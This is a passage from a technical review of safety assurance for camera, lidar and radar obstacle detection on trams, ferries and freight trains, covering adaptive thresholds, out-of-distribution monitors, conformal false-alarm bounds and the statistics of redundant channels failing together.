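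This rule gives a guarantee without any assumption about the weather. Each miss lowers the threshold, and if a threshold below zero makes the tram treat the track as blocked, no more misses can occur until it rises again. Starting from 0.3, the number of misses in $T$ demands can therefore never exceed

$$0.01\,T + 7$$

which allows at most 17 misses in 1,000 demands. The price can be high, because a threshold just below $-0.049$ needs about 99 demands to get back to zero. At 20 demands an hour, the tram would treat the track as blocked for about five hours.

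The guarantee depends on labels arriving promptly. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that if labels arrive up to $D$ rounds late, some constants in such guarantees grow by a factor of $D$. For the tram, a delay of 20 demands, or about an hour, would raise the allowance for extra misses from 7 to about 26. A label can also arrive in time for the calculation but too late to be useful, since staff who review the video the next morning may lower the threshold after the fog has cleared.

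A tram can often label its own late detections. Suppose it should report a pedestrian at 80 m but first does so at 55 m. At 40 km/h, the tram covers those 25 m in just over two seconds, and it can still stop in 51 m with normal braking. If the person is standing beside the rails, the tram may not confirm them until it is 10 m away. In both cases, software can find in the recording that the detector should have reported the person earlier, and count a miss.

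The adaptive method can make the detector worse if nobody notices its misses. For example, a ferry may pass an unlit kayak at dusk without anyone on board ever knowing it was there. If the ferry's log contains only the boats that were detected, every recorded demand is a success and the threshold keeps rising, from 0.3 to 0.5 after 400 such demands. In the example with 999 pedestrians, the same change raised the number of misses from 49 to 83.

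The tram has a milder version of this problem. Someone may step away before the tram gets close enough to confirm they were there, and an object that the camera cannot recognise at any distance never produces a label. When the software has no label, it should leave the threshold unchanged instead of assuming a success. Even then, if labels are missing more often for missed obstacles, the guarantee covers only the demands with labels.

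Adaptive methods also learn from errors, so they suit errors that are frequent and harmless. A report at 55 m instead of 80 m is such an error if the tram can still stop. A complete miss is dangerous, and under the freight train's target it should happen only once in 833,000 demands. The train might already have hit several people before the method had enough misses to adjust the threshold.

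## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation

A bound for changed conditions holds only while those conditions stay within the limits engineers assumed, such as the weather limits in the operational design domain (ODD) or the radius of an ambiguity set. An out-of-distribution monitor flags inputs unlike those for which engineers established the detector's performance. This gives the vehicle a chance to slow down, stop or call for help before it relies on a result that no bound covers.

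### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | What it can reveal | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Measured weather and light | Fog, rain or darkness outside the permitted range | Unfamiliar objects in good weather |
| The camera lens | Dirt, drops or ice | Anything beyond the lens |
| Distance of the network's internal features from those of training images | Scenes unlike the training data | Small objects that barely change the features |
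| Disagreement between several models | Inputs that the models interpret differently | Objects that all of them ignore |
| Consistency over time | A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames | Someone the detector never found |
| Consistency with a map | A signal post that the detector should find but doesn't | Objects that are not on the map |

Weather instruments are the easiest to trust because the ODD limits are explicit numbers. The monitor should treat a missing reading as outside the limits. It also needs a separate limit for returning to normal operation. For example, a tram that slows down when visibility falls below 300 m could wait until visibility reaches 350 m before speeding up, to avoid switching repeatedly between the two speeds.

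Costa de Oliveira and colleagues point out that most methods for detecting a covered surveillance camera need a known, static background, which a moving vehicle doesn't have. In earlier work, they suggested using skewness instead, a measure of how lopsided an image's distribution of brightness values is. Dirt on the lens also stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past.

Mapped landmarks can be used to test the detector on every trip. If it normally finds a certain signal post at 100 m but today finds it only at 50 m, visibility or the camera has probably deteriorated, even if every instrument reads normal. A post is easier to detect than a pedestrian, so passing this test does not show that the detector would find a pedestrian.

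*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds the flow of data and the network's response time to the list of things to monitor. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty street, the image still looks familiar, and only a check on timestamps or motion would reveal the fault.

A monitor can also track the vehicle's own motion. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) trains a model to predict a vessel's future state and whether that state will be unusual, so that the shipmaster can act in advance. The model's performance varied between vessels and noise levels, and the model would not flag a strange object in the water.

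### A decision rule based on distance

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, adapted a distance-based monitor to harbour scenes. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, describes the camera image in one sentence about objects and hazards relevant to navigation.
2. A second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, $e$. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
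3. The monitor compares $e$ with the lists $e_1, \dots, e_{1000}$ from 1,000 ordinary images and calculates the score

$$s(e) = 1 - \max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 0.2375.

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A scene counts as familiar if it is close enough to at least one of the 1,000 ordinary images. The team scored each ordinary image against the other 999 and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.

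Other monitors apply similar rules to the detector's internal features. Applying the rule to a sentence instead makes it sensitive to meaning, but a swimmer left out of the sentence cannot affect the score.

In the test, the monitor caught all ten synthetic anomalies, including a dock on fire, ice sheets and floating containers. It raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. With only ten anomalies tested, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection rate is at least 74 per cent. This bound applies only to scenes like the ones the team created.

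### Bounding the false alarms

Conformal p-values can turn any such score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. In the method that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse, engineers keep $n$ familiar images apart from the training data and score each one. If $k$ of them look at least as unusual as the new image, the new image's p-value is

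$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, for the same reason as in conformal prediction. This bound holds even if the score is useless, but the monitor would then catch very few unfamiliar scenes.

With $n$ calibration images, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$. As with conformal risk control, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on average over calibration sets therefore requires at least 999 images. Guaranteeing it with 95 per cent confidence requires 2,995. With 999 images, the true rate exceeds 0.3 per cent for one calibration set in twenty. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to search for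 the matching threshold.

A slow change, such as a lens turning cloudy, may never push a single image over the threshold. Engineers can combine the p-values of many images into one test, but these p-values are correlated because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, raises too many false alarms if engineers ignore this correlation. With three times as many new images as calibration images, a test designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5 per cent. Adjusting the test's critical value corrects the error.

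### Why missed alarms have no such bound

The calibration images are all familiar, so they cannot show how an unfamiliar scene would score. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent raises no alarm on 99.9 per cent of familiar images, and an unfamiliar object may produce an image very close to one of these. For example, a grey mattress on the concrete between the rails may have almost the same features as an empty track. Unless a monitor always raises an alarm, it could miss every unfamiliar object in a given month, if they all resembled familiar scenes in this way, while its false-alarm guarantee still held.

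Engineers can bound the share of objects on a specified list that the monitor misses. If they choose 59 objects at random from a long list, place them on the track and get an alarm for each one, they can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor detects at least 95 per cent of the list. The result does not apply to objects that are not on the list.

### When detection is possible in principle

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any monitor in a given class can achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

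If those pairs are unrestricted, the problem is not learnable. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), explains how overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs causes this. For example, a faint grey spot in the harbour camera's images may be a wave, which is familiar, or an inflatable toy, which is not. The monitor should raise an alarm only if toys are common enough, but the training data cannot show how common they are.

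Detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when no image can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of monitors that have a finite VC dimension and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough for learning from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

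For monitors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{1{,}228{,}800}$ possible colour images of 640 × 640 pixels, so the result does not give a practical sample size.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which assumptions about the data are enough.

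| Assumption | Is detection learnable? | Can engineers know in advance how many examples they need? |
|---|---|---|
| No input can be both familiar and unfamiliar | No | – |
| Every unfamiliar input is more than a distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
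| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a continuous density over a convex region | Yes | No |

The "no" in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Under the minimum-distance assumption, a detector can simply raise an alarm for any input more than $\tau$ from every training example. It then never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

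The harbour monitor has the same form, but Christensen and colleagues derived its threshold from false alarms instead of a known separation. It would never miss an unfamiliar scene if all such scenes scored above 0.2375, but nobody can check this for scenes they haven't thought of. Covering the familiar region can also take billions of examples, for instance if familiar scenes vary by ten times $\tau$ in each of ten independent features.

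Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have favourable properties, such as clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An assessor should therefore ask how different the unfamiliar test objects were from the familiar ones.

### Published detection and false-alarm rates

For driving, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares seven methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images with objects outside the 19 categories of a common driving dataset. When each method's threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the pixels on unfamiliar objects, the best method, OodDINO, wrongly flags 2.1 per cent of ordinary pixels. The paper's own method, which needs no extra training, wrongly flags 61.6 per cent, the highest share of the seven.

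These rates count pixels, so they are a poor guide to how often a vehicle would raise an alarm. In an image of 640 × 640 pixels, 2.1 per cent is more than 8,000 pixels, and a car that stopped whenever a pixel was flagged might be unable to drive. A detector could also catch 95 per cent of pixels by finding every large object and missing every small one.

Lidar monitors can also flag ordinary objects as unfamiliar. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows its method detecting armchairs, fallen branches and packages, while earlier methods flagged tree trunks in forests. With those earlier methods, a tram on a tree-lined street would get many false alarms.

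There is less evidence from railways. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey that also covers track and vehicle faults, finds that operational railways still make limited use of these methods. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), single-camera software cannot detect types of object that were not labelled in its training data and may mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

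*RailVQA* (2026) gives one illustrative example in which the detector reports no objects in 20 consecutive frames while a bicycle lies across the rails. A large image-and-text model then receives a message to ignore the detector and examine the scene directly, and it finds the bicycle. The reason given in the message is the absence of people and cars, which is normal on an open railway. If an empty list is enough to trigger the check, the large model would have to examine most of the journey, and its false-alarm rate would matter far more than this one success.

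### How far a monitor can reduce the miss rate

Suppose that 2 per cent of demands involve something unfamiliar, that the monitor catches 95 per cent of these, and that the detector misses 30 per cent of the rest. The remaining miss probability per demand is

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 3 \times 10^{-4}$$

Without the monitor, the figure would be $6 \times 10^{-3}$, so the monitor reduces it by a factor of 20, provided the vehicle responds safely to every alarm. The figure excludes misses on familiar demands, which add to the total.

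This is well below the regional train's target of 1 per cent but 250 times the freight train's limit of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to catch 99.98 per cent of unfamiliar demands. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 unfamiliar demands with no missed alarms. If a single train faces two demands a day and 2 per cent of them are unfamiliar, it would need 9 million operating hours to encounter that many.

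The 30 per cent figure also needs its own evidence, because it applies only to unfamiliar objects that the monitor accepted. Both the monitor and the detector may miss an object that blends into the track. If the detector missed every object that the monitor accepted, the result would be $10^{-3}$.

False alarms add up quickly. A monitor that makes one decision a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces

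$$3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 3.6 \text{ false alarms an hour}$$

A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, like the harbour monitor's, would produce 144 false alarms an hour at one image per second. Limiting false alarms to one in an 18-hour day requires a rate of about 0.0015 per cent, and a conformal p-value can be that low only with at least about 65,000 calibration images.

To filter out false alarms, engineers can require an alarm to persist for several decisions before the vehicle reacts. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, but a strange shadow can last three seconds and cause all of them. Waiting also reduces the distance left for braking. A tram at 40 km/h that first detects an obstacle at 80 m needs 51 m to stop, which leaves 29 m, or 2.6 seconds, for waiting. The harbour monitor makes a decision only every one to two seconds, so each further decision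 it waits for adds that much delay.

### Responding to an alarm

Slowing down is the least disruptive response for a tram. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 40 for half a minute adds about 15 seconds to the journey and cuts the braking distance from 51 m to 13 m. With 3.6 false alarms an hour, the total delay is about a minute per hour. Stopping each time would be much more disruptive, and the tram might stop in the middle of a junction. Control-room staff would then have to use pictures from the camera that triggered the alarm to decide whether the tram can creep forward. Emergency braking should be reserved for a confirmed obstacle, because it can injure standing passengers.

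A car can pull over only if there is free space at the roadside, and it may have to find that space with the same cameras. Stopping in its lane avoids the need to find space but risks a rear-end collision.

A ferry needs its thrusters to hold its position against wind and current. Christensen and colleagues tested a complete sequence of alarm, fallback and human takeover on the small ferry milliAmpere. They designed the sequence around a 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships. The draft requires a vessel that leaves its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control at any time.

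The operator needs time to understand the situation. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments that suggest operators need more than 20 seconds to take over an automated inland vessel, even in simple situations. A motorboat at 20 knots covers about 200 m in 20 seconds. In another study they cite, operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

Holding position can also be the wrong choice, such as next to a burning boat. For such cases, the milliAmpere system draws short paths that stay on water on the camera image, and an image-and-text model chooses one or holds position. On test images of fires, the chosen paths led further from the fire than those chosen by simple rules that ignore the meaning of the scene. Models that answered in under ten seconds were almost as good at interpreting the scenes as slower ones, and at the fallback speed of 1 knot the ferry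 moves about 5 m in that time. But another neural network identifies the water in the image, so an unfamiliar scene could also cause errors in which paths are treated as safe.

### Watching for harm instead of novelty

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A tram in new advertising colours may trigger an alarm even though the detector finds every pedestrian around it. But the detector may often miss a familiar sight, such as a half-hidden child.

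Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor, KGFP, to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 misses people. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. KGFP compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It converts each set of features into 64 numbers and accepts the image only if the cosine similarity between the two lists exceeds 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers would almost never be that similar, so meaningless features should trigger an alarm.

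The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The team set each monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 5 per cent of safe ordinary photographs. The last column covers six image types, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
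| Distance to training images | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the distance monitor hardly helps, because most misses there have little to do with how unfamiliar the image is. KGFP cuts the share of missed people in accepted images by 57 per cent on these photographs, which is good evidence for training a monitor on failures, at least when the failures in operation resemble those in training. In bad weather the reduction is only 16 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent recall on unfamiliar image types too, but the average in its results is 34.2 per cent.

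Even on ordinary photographs, the detector misses 15.5 per cent of people in accepted images. KGFP was also trained only on missed people, so its training does not cover other objects, such as a scooter lying across the rails.

### The monitor's own distribution shift

Critics object that a monitor of this kind is itself a neural network and may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the detector. KGFP's results support this objection. Given one safe and one unsafe image, KGFP ranks the two correctly 93 per cent of the time for ordinary photographs but only 80 per cent for the unfamiliar types. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that images far outside DINO's training data could degrade the monitor's performance.

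An imperfect monitor is still useful, because a miss goes unnoticed only when the monitor and the detector fail on the same demand. However, multiplying their failure rates is not a justified way to calculate how often this happens. Both networks receive the same image, and glare that hides a kayak from the detector may also hide it from the monitor. Fog sensors and lens checks are less likely to share the network's weaknesses, but they cannot recognise a strange object. Another approach is to check each detection the network reports, but this cannot reveal a missed obstacle, because a miss produces no detection.

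The false-alarm guarantee can fail too. If a city puts up Christmas lights, every evening image may look unusual and trigger an alarm throughout December. Engineers can add December images to the calibration set to stop this, but people should first check those images for obstacles that the detector missed. If such images are included, the monitor will treat similar scenes as familiar.

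## Combining several detection channels and testing whether they fail together

A second detection channel helps only if it detects obstacles that the first one misses. Gleirscher and colleagues calculated that a driverless freight train could stay below $10^{-7}$ missed obstacles per hour using only camera channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

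### Two channels and a voter

Each module in their design has two channels with separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. One channel runs a neural network, and the other runs conventional image processing with hand-written rules. A voter, a simple program that compares the two outputs, reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter passes on the shorter distance. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault.

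The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voter fails. Gleirscher and colleagues derived these cases from a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures can cause a dangerous event.

### Searching for overlooked types of obstacle

To estimate each channel's miss rate, Gleirscher and colleagues group images into classes that the software handles in the same way. For the network, two images are roughly in the same class if one could gradually turn into the other without the network's output changing at any point. For the conventional channel, all images in a class follow the same path through the program.

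The test draws random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every known class has come up at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of coupons. If an image falls into class $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average number of draws needed is

$$E = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_i \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

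For the six faces of a die, this gives 14.7 rolls. Rare classes take much longer. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example with 330 rare classes, which takes 52,617 images on average. The paper uses five batches of 90,000 images. If none of the 450,000 images reveals a new class, it concludes that any unknown class makes up at most one image in 100,000, which it considers acceptable.

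The first conclusion is reasonable, since the $3/n$ rule for tests without a miss gives a similar limit. The second does not hold if every channel misses the unknown class. Half the images in the example show an obstacle, so the class could make up one obstacle in 50,000. At 2 demands in 24 hours, missing every obstacle in the class would produce $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ misses per hour, 17 times the target.

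The test also cannot reveal types of obstacle missing from the database. Peleska and colleagues had to invent their figures because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed in 2023, and they expect engineers to need many artificially altered images even after one becomes available.

### Comparing the pixels each channel uses

To test independence, software first identifies which pixels were essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected under independence, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If the test finds no relation, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent too.

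Detection channels that use different pixels can still fail together. For example, if the network finds pedestrians by their head and shoulders and the conventional software finds them by their legs, dark clothing at night can hide a pedestrian from both. The test should therefore compare which pedestrians each channel misses.

Even then, a test that finds no relation between the channels' misses is only weak evidence that they are independent. Suppose each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and 1 per cent of those misses have a cause that affects both channels. A chi-squared test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need about 85,000 encounters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this dependence.

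### From one module to three

Gleirscher and colleagues then model the module as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a system moves between states at random times and the next move depends only on the current state. The states follow an image through sensing, perception, communication and voting. A program called a model checker calculates the probability that this process ends in a miss, as a function of the two channels' miss probabilities. Sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, so the module's miss probability is close to the product of the two:

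$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

The model covers one processing cycle per obstacle, not a whole approach.

Some of the paper's intermediate figures are wrong, though the errors don't affect the final result. With 2 demands in 24 hours, one module has a hazard rate of $0.0016 \times 2/24$, or $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, but the paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Peleska and colleagues give the correct figure. The paper also puts a module's miss probability between 0.0016 and 0.005 when each channel's is between 0.02 and 0.1, but multiplying the two channels' probabilities gives a range of 0.0004 to 0.01. The later report changes the lower end to 0.0001, which is also wrong.

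The complete system has three modules with different training and different image software. A second voter stops the train unless all three modules agree that the track is clear, so a miss requires all six channels to fail:

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 290 times below the target. However, the channels share the voter, and even the strictest railway integrity level allows a dangerous failure rate of almost $10^{-8}$ per hour, so a realistic figure for the whole system would be closer to $10^{-8}$, which still meets the target.

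This design causes more false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel falsely reports an obstacle once every 100 hours, at different times, the train stops about every 17 hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a system that brakes only when two of the three modules report an obstacle. With channels that miss 4 per cent of obstacles, that system would have a hazard rate of $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. To meet the target, each channel could miss only about 2.5 per cent.

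### What a few shared misses do to the result

A common-cause failure is one event that makes several channels fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, defines the quantities needed to include it in the calculation. If $q_{cc}$ is the probability that a common cause defeats both of two barriers, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their failure probabilities when it is absent, then both fail with probability

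$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

When $q_1$ and $q_2$ are small, even a small $q_{cc}$ can dominate.

If 1 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all six channels, the probability of such a miss is 1 per cent of 0.04, or 0.0004 per demand. The table gives hazard rates per hour with and without these shared misses.

| Design | Independent channels | 1 per cent of misses shared |
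|---|---|---|
| One channel | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| One module | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Three modules, train stops if two report an obstacle | $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Two modules, train stops if either does | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Three modules, train stops if any does | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

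If the channels share 1 per cent of their misses, the full design's miss rate is more than 300 times the target, and adding the third module barely reduces it. If the channels are independent, the third module cuts the rate by a factor of about 600. To meet the target, the channels can share no more than about one miss in 33,000.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise bad weather as a common cause that they cannot remove, but they argue that the sensors can detect it. In fog, successive images look identical and contain no discernible shapes, and in snow or a sandstorm they look like white noise. The researchers expect at least one channel to report the fault, which leads to an emergency stop, and they assume independence only for the remaining time.

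The detection channels could plausibly report a fault when fog hides everything. But when visibility is 500 m, the sleepers 20 m ahead keep 89 per cent of their contrast, while a person 400 m away keeps only 9 per cent. The image is full of clear shapes, so nothing in it would prompt any channel to report a fault, yet all six may miss the person. Low sun and darkness can have the same effect.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors caused by imperfect training.

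### Independence given the weather

Channels can fail independently in each kind of weather and still fail together far too often overall. Suppose each channel misses 2 per cent of obstacles in clear air and 22 per cent in thin fog, and that 10 per cent of encounters happen in thin fog. The average miss rate is still 4 per cent. But the probability that all six channels miss an obstacle is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^6 + 0.1 \times 0.22^6 = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

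or $9.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, nine times the target. Almost all of it comes from the fog.

A standard fault tree treats its starting events as independent, so it leaves out causes they share. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares such a tree with a causal network for two redundant sensors. In a causal network, fog can appear as a cause of errors in both sensors. The example uses illustrative data, so it shows how to set up the calculation but does not provide a miss rate.

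Calculating a separate rate for each kind of weather does not remove the problem completely, because encounters in the same weather also differ in difficulty. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two channels' chances of missing a particular encounter, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be their averages over all encounters. If the channels fail independently within each encounter, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \text{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

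The covariance is positive when encounters that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. A distant, half-hidden person in grey clothes covers only a few pixels and barely stands out from the background, which makes them hard to detect with either conventional image processing or a neural network. Using different algorithms or training data may therefore not make the channels independent.

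*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two models for redundant sensors: a binomial model for independent errors and a beta-binomial model for dependent ones. In the beta-binomial model, the miss probability varies smoothly from one encounter to the next. Applied to the six freight train channels, it gives these results:

| Correlation between any two channels' misses | Hazard rate per hour |
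|---|---|
| 0 | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 0.01 | $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.05 | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.1 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The design meets the target only if the correlation is below about 0.035, but a measured correlation below that would not be enough to show that it does. When 1 per cent of misses are shared by all channels, the correlation between any two is also about 0.01, but the hazard rate is $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, about 7,500 times higher than the beta-binomial model gives. The difference comes from how often all six channels fail at once, which tests on pairs of channels cannot measure.

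### Different kinds of sensor

Supporters of redundancy reply that the channels should use sensors that work on different physical principles, such as radar, lidar and thermal cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues also recommend adding other sensor types. If a radar misses 10 per cent of people regardless of the weather, fog creates no covariance between the radar's misses and the camera's. Together they miss 0.4 per cent of people, the product of their average miss rates, even though the camera is much worse in fog.

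Other factors can still affect both sensors. Suppose that one person in ten is a child, that the camera misses 3 per cent of adults and 13 per cent of children, and that the radar misses 8 per cent of adults and 28 per cent of children. The averages are still 4 and 10 per cent, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.4 to 0.58 per cent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly concludes that different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it.

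Road data support the case for radar. In the tests in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), sensor combinations that included radar did better in fog and snow, while camera and lidar together became much worse in rain or snow. The objects were cars, buses and trucks, which reflect radar far better than a pedestrian does. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) shows one scene in which a partly blocked lidar found no objects. Adding a clean camera image restored detection, whereas the lidar alone found an object only five frames later, when the object was closer.

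An extra sensor can also make detection worse. *RAF* (2026) combines camera, lidar and radar. When the camera image was completely obscured, adding it in either of two ordinary ways lowered performance below the baseline. This happened because the software merges data from all the sensors before it detects anything, so bad camera data can spoil the rest. RAF's own method, which learns to suppress unreliable image regions, performed close to the baseline. A voter that accepts a report from any channel avoids the problem but produces more false alarms.

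These studies are good evidence that diverse sensors help in bad weather. But they measure how well the combined system detects objects, so an engineer cannot use them to work out the joint miss rate, which is how often two separate sensors miss the same object.

Sensors can also share faults unrelated to the weather. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sensors may not fail independently when software freezes or delays the data, or when the calibration between sensors is wrong. With a calibration fault, each sensor still appears to work normally.

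In *Automated Maneuvering of Networked Vessels in Confined Waters*, Eisenblätter et al. (2025) combined lidar, radar and AIS on the 52 m research vessel Deneb in the port of Rostock. The software uses the vessel's estimated position and heading to place lidar and radar data in the same coordinates. If the heading were wrong by one degree, an obstacle 300 m away would appear about 5 m to the side of its true position in both sets of data. Comparing lidar with radar would not reveal this shared error.

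The sensors on the Deneb also do different jobs. Lidar and AIS supply the tracks of other vessels, while lidar and radar supply the map of static obstacles. The ferry can therefore track a moving kayak without AIS only by lidar. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this "incomplete multisensor redundancy", where each sensor provides a different part of the required information. An operator should count two channels as redundant for kayaks only if each can make the ferry slow down or turn for one.

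### Measuring joint misses

To measure joint misses, engineers run all the channels on the same encounters. Suppose a camera and a radar produce these invented results for 2,000 people on or near a railway track:

| | Radar finds the person | Radar misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the person | 1,734 | 186 |
| Camera misses the person | 66 | 14 |

The camera misses 4 per cent and the radar misses 10 per cent, so we would expect 8 joint misses if the sensors failed independently. There were 14, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 5.2. A value that high would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if the sensors were independent.

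The 14 joint misses amount to 0.7 per cent. If the sensors failed independently, the expected rate would be 0.4 per cent, so the estimated shared part is 0.3 percentage points. For a safety calculation, it's simpler to bound the joint rate directly. Its 95 per cent upper limit is 1.1 per cent, almost three times the product of the two miss rates and just above the 1 per cent target for regional trains. If the two sensors had never missed the same person, the limit would have been $3/2{,}000$, or 0.15 per cent.

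As with a single detector, engineers need recordings from many days and a separate limit for each kind of weather. They also need a record of encounters that does not come from the channels, because a person whom both sensors miss appears in neither log. They can create this record by placing dummies at known positions, since people who review video may also overlook a person in fog.

For the freight train, this measurement removes most of the reduction in testing that made redundancy attractive. Engineers would need 2.5 million encounters with no case of all six channels missing the obstacle, the same number as for a single detector with the same target.

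Studying only the camera's misses makes the work easier but does not reduce the number of encounters needed. If other channels find the obstacle in all of 300 encounters that the camera missed, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the camera's misses are shared. To show with the same confidence that at most one in 33,000 is shared, they would need about 100,000 camera misses, with the other channels finding the obstacle every time. At a miss rate of 4 per cent, collecting those misses would take 2.5 million encounters. Testing mostly in fog and darkness would produce misses faster, but engineers would then need to know how often each of those conditions causes misses in service.

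## Turning detection errors into a bound on collisions

Even a well-measured miss rate is not a collision rate, because the danger depends on whether the misses come singly or one after another.

### Ten frames at 50 km/h

With normal braking, the Potsdam tram needs about 80 m to stop from 50 km/h. Suppose its camera records ten frames per second, and the detector can first detect a pedestrian standing on the rails at 94 m. The tram takes one second to cover the 14 m to the braking point, so the detector has ten frames in which to find the pedestrian. If it misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tram travels 1.4 m closer before the next, which does no harm.

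If the detector misses each frame with a probability of 4 per cent, independently of the others, it misses all ten frames with probability $0.04^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$. But if fog covers the track throughout one approach in 25, and the detector misses every frame in fog and none otherwise, the probability of missing all ten is 4 per cent, even though the miss rate per frame is the same.

Most causes of misses fall in between. Let $r$ be the probability that the detector misses a frame given that it missed the previous one. The chance of missing all ten frames is then $0.04\,r^9$.

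| $r$ | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all ten frames |
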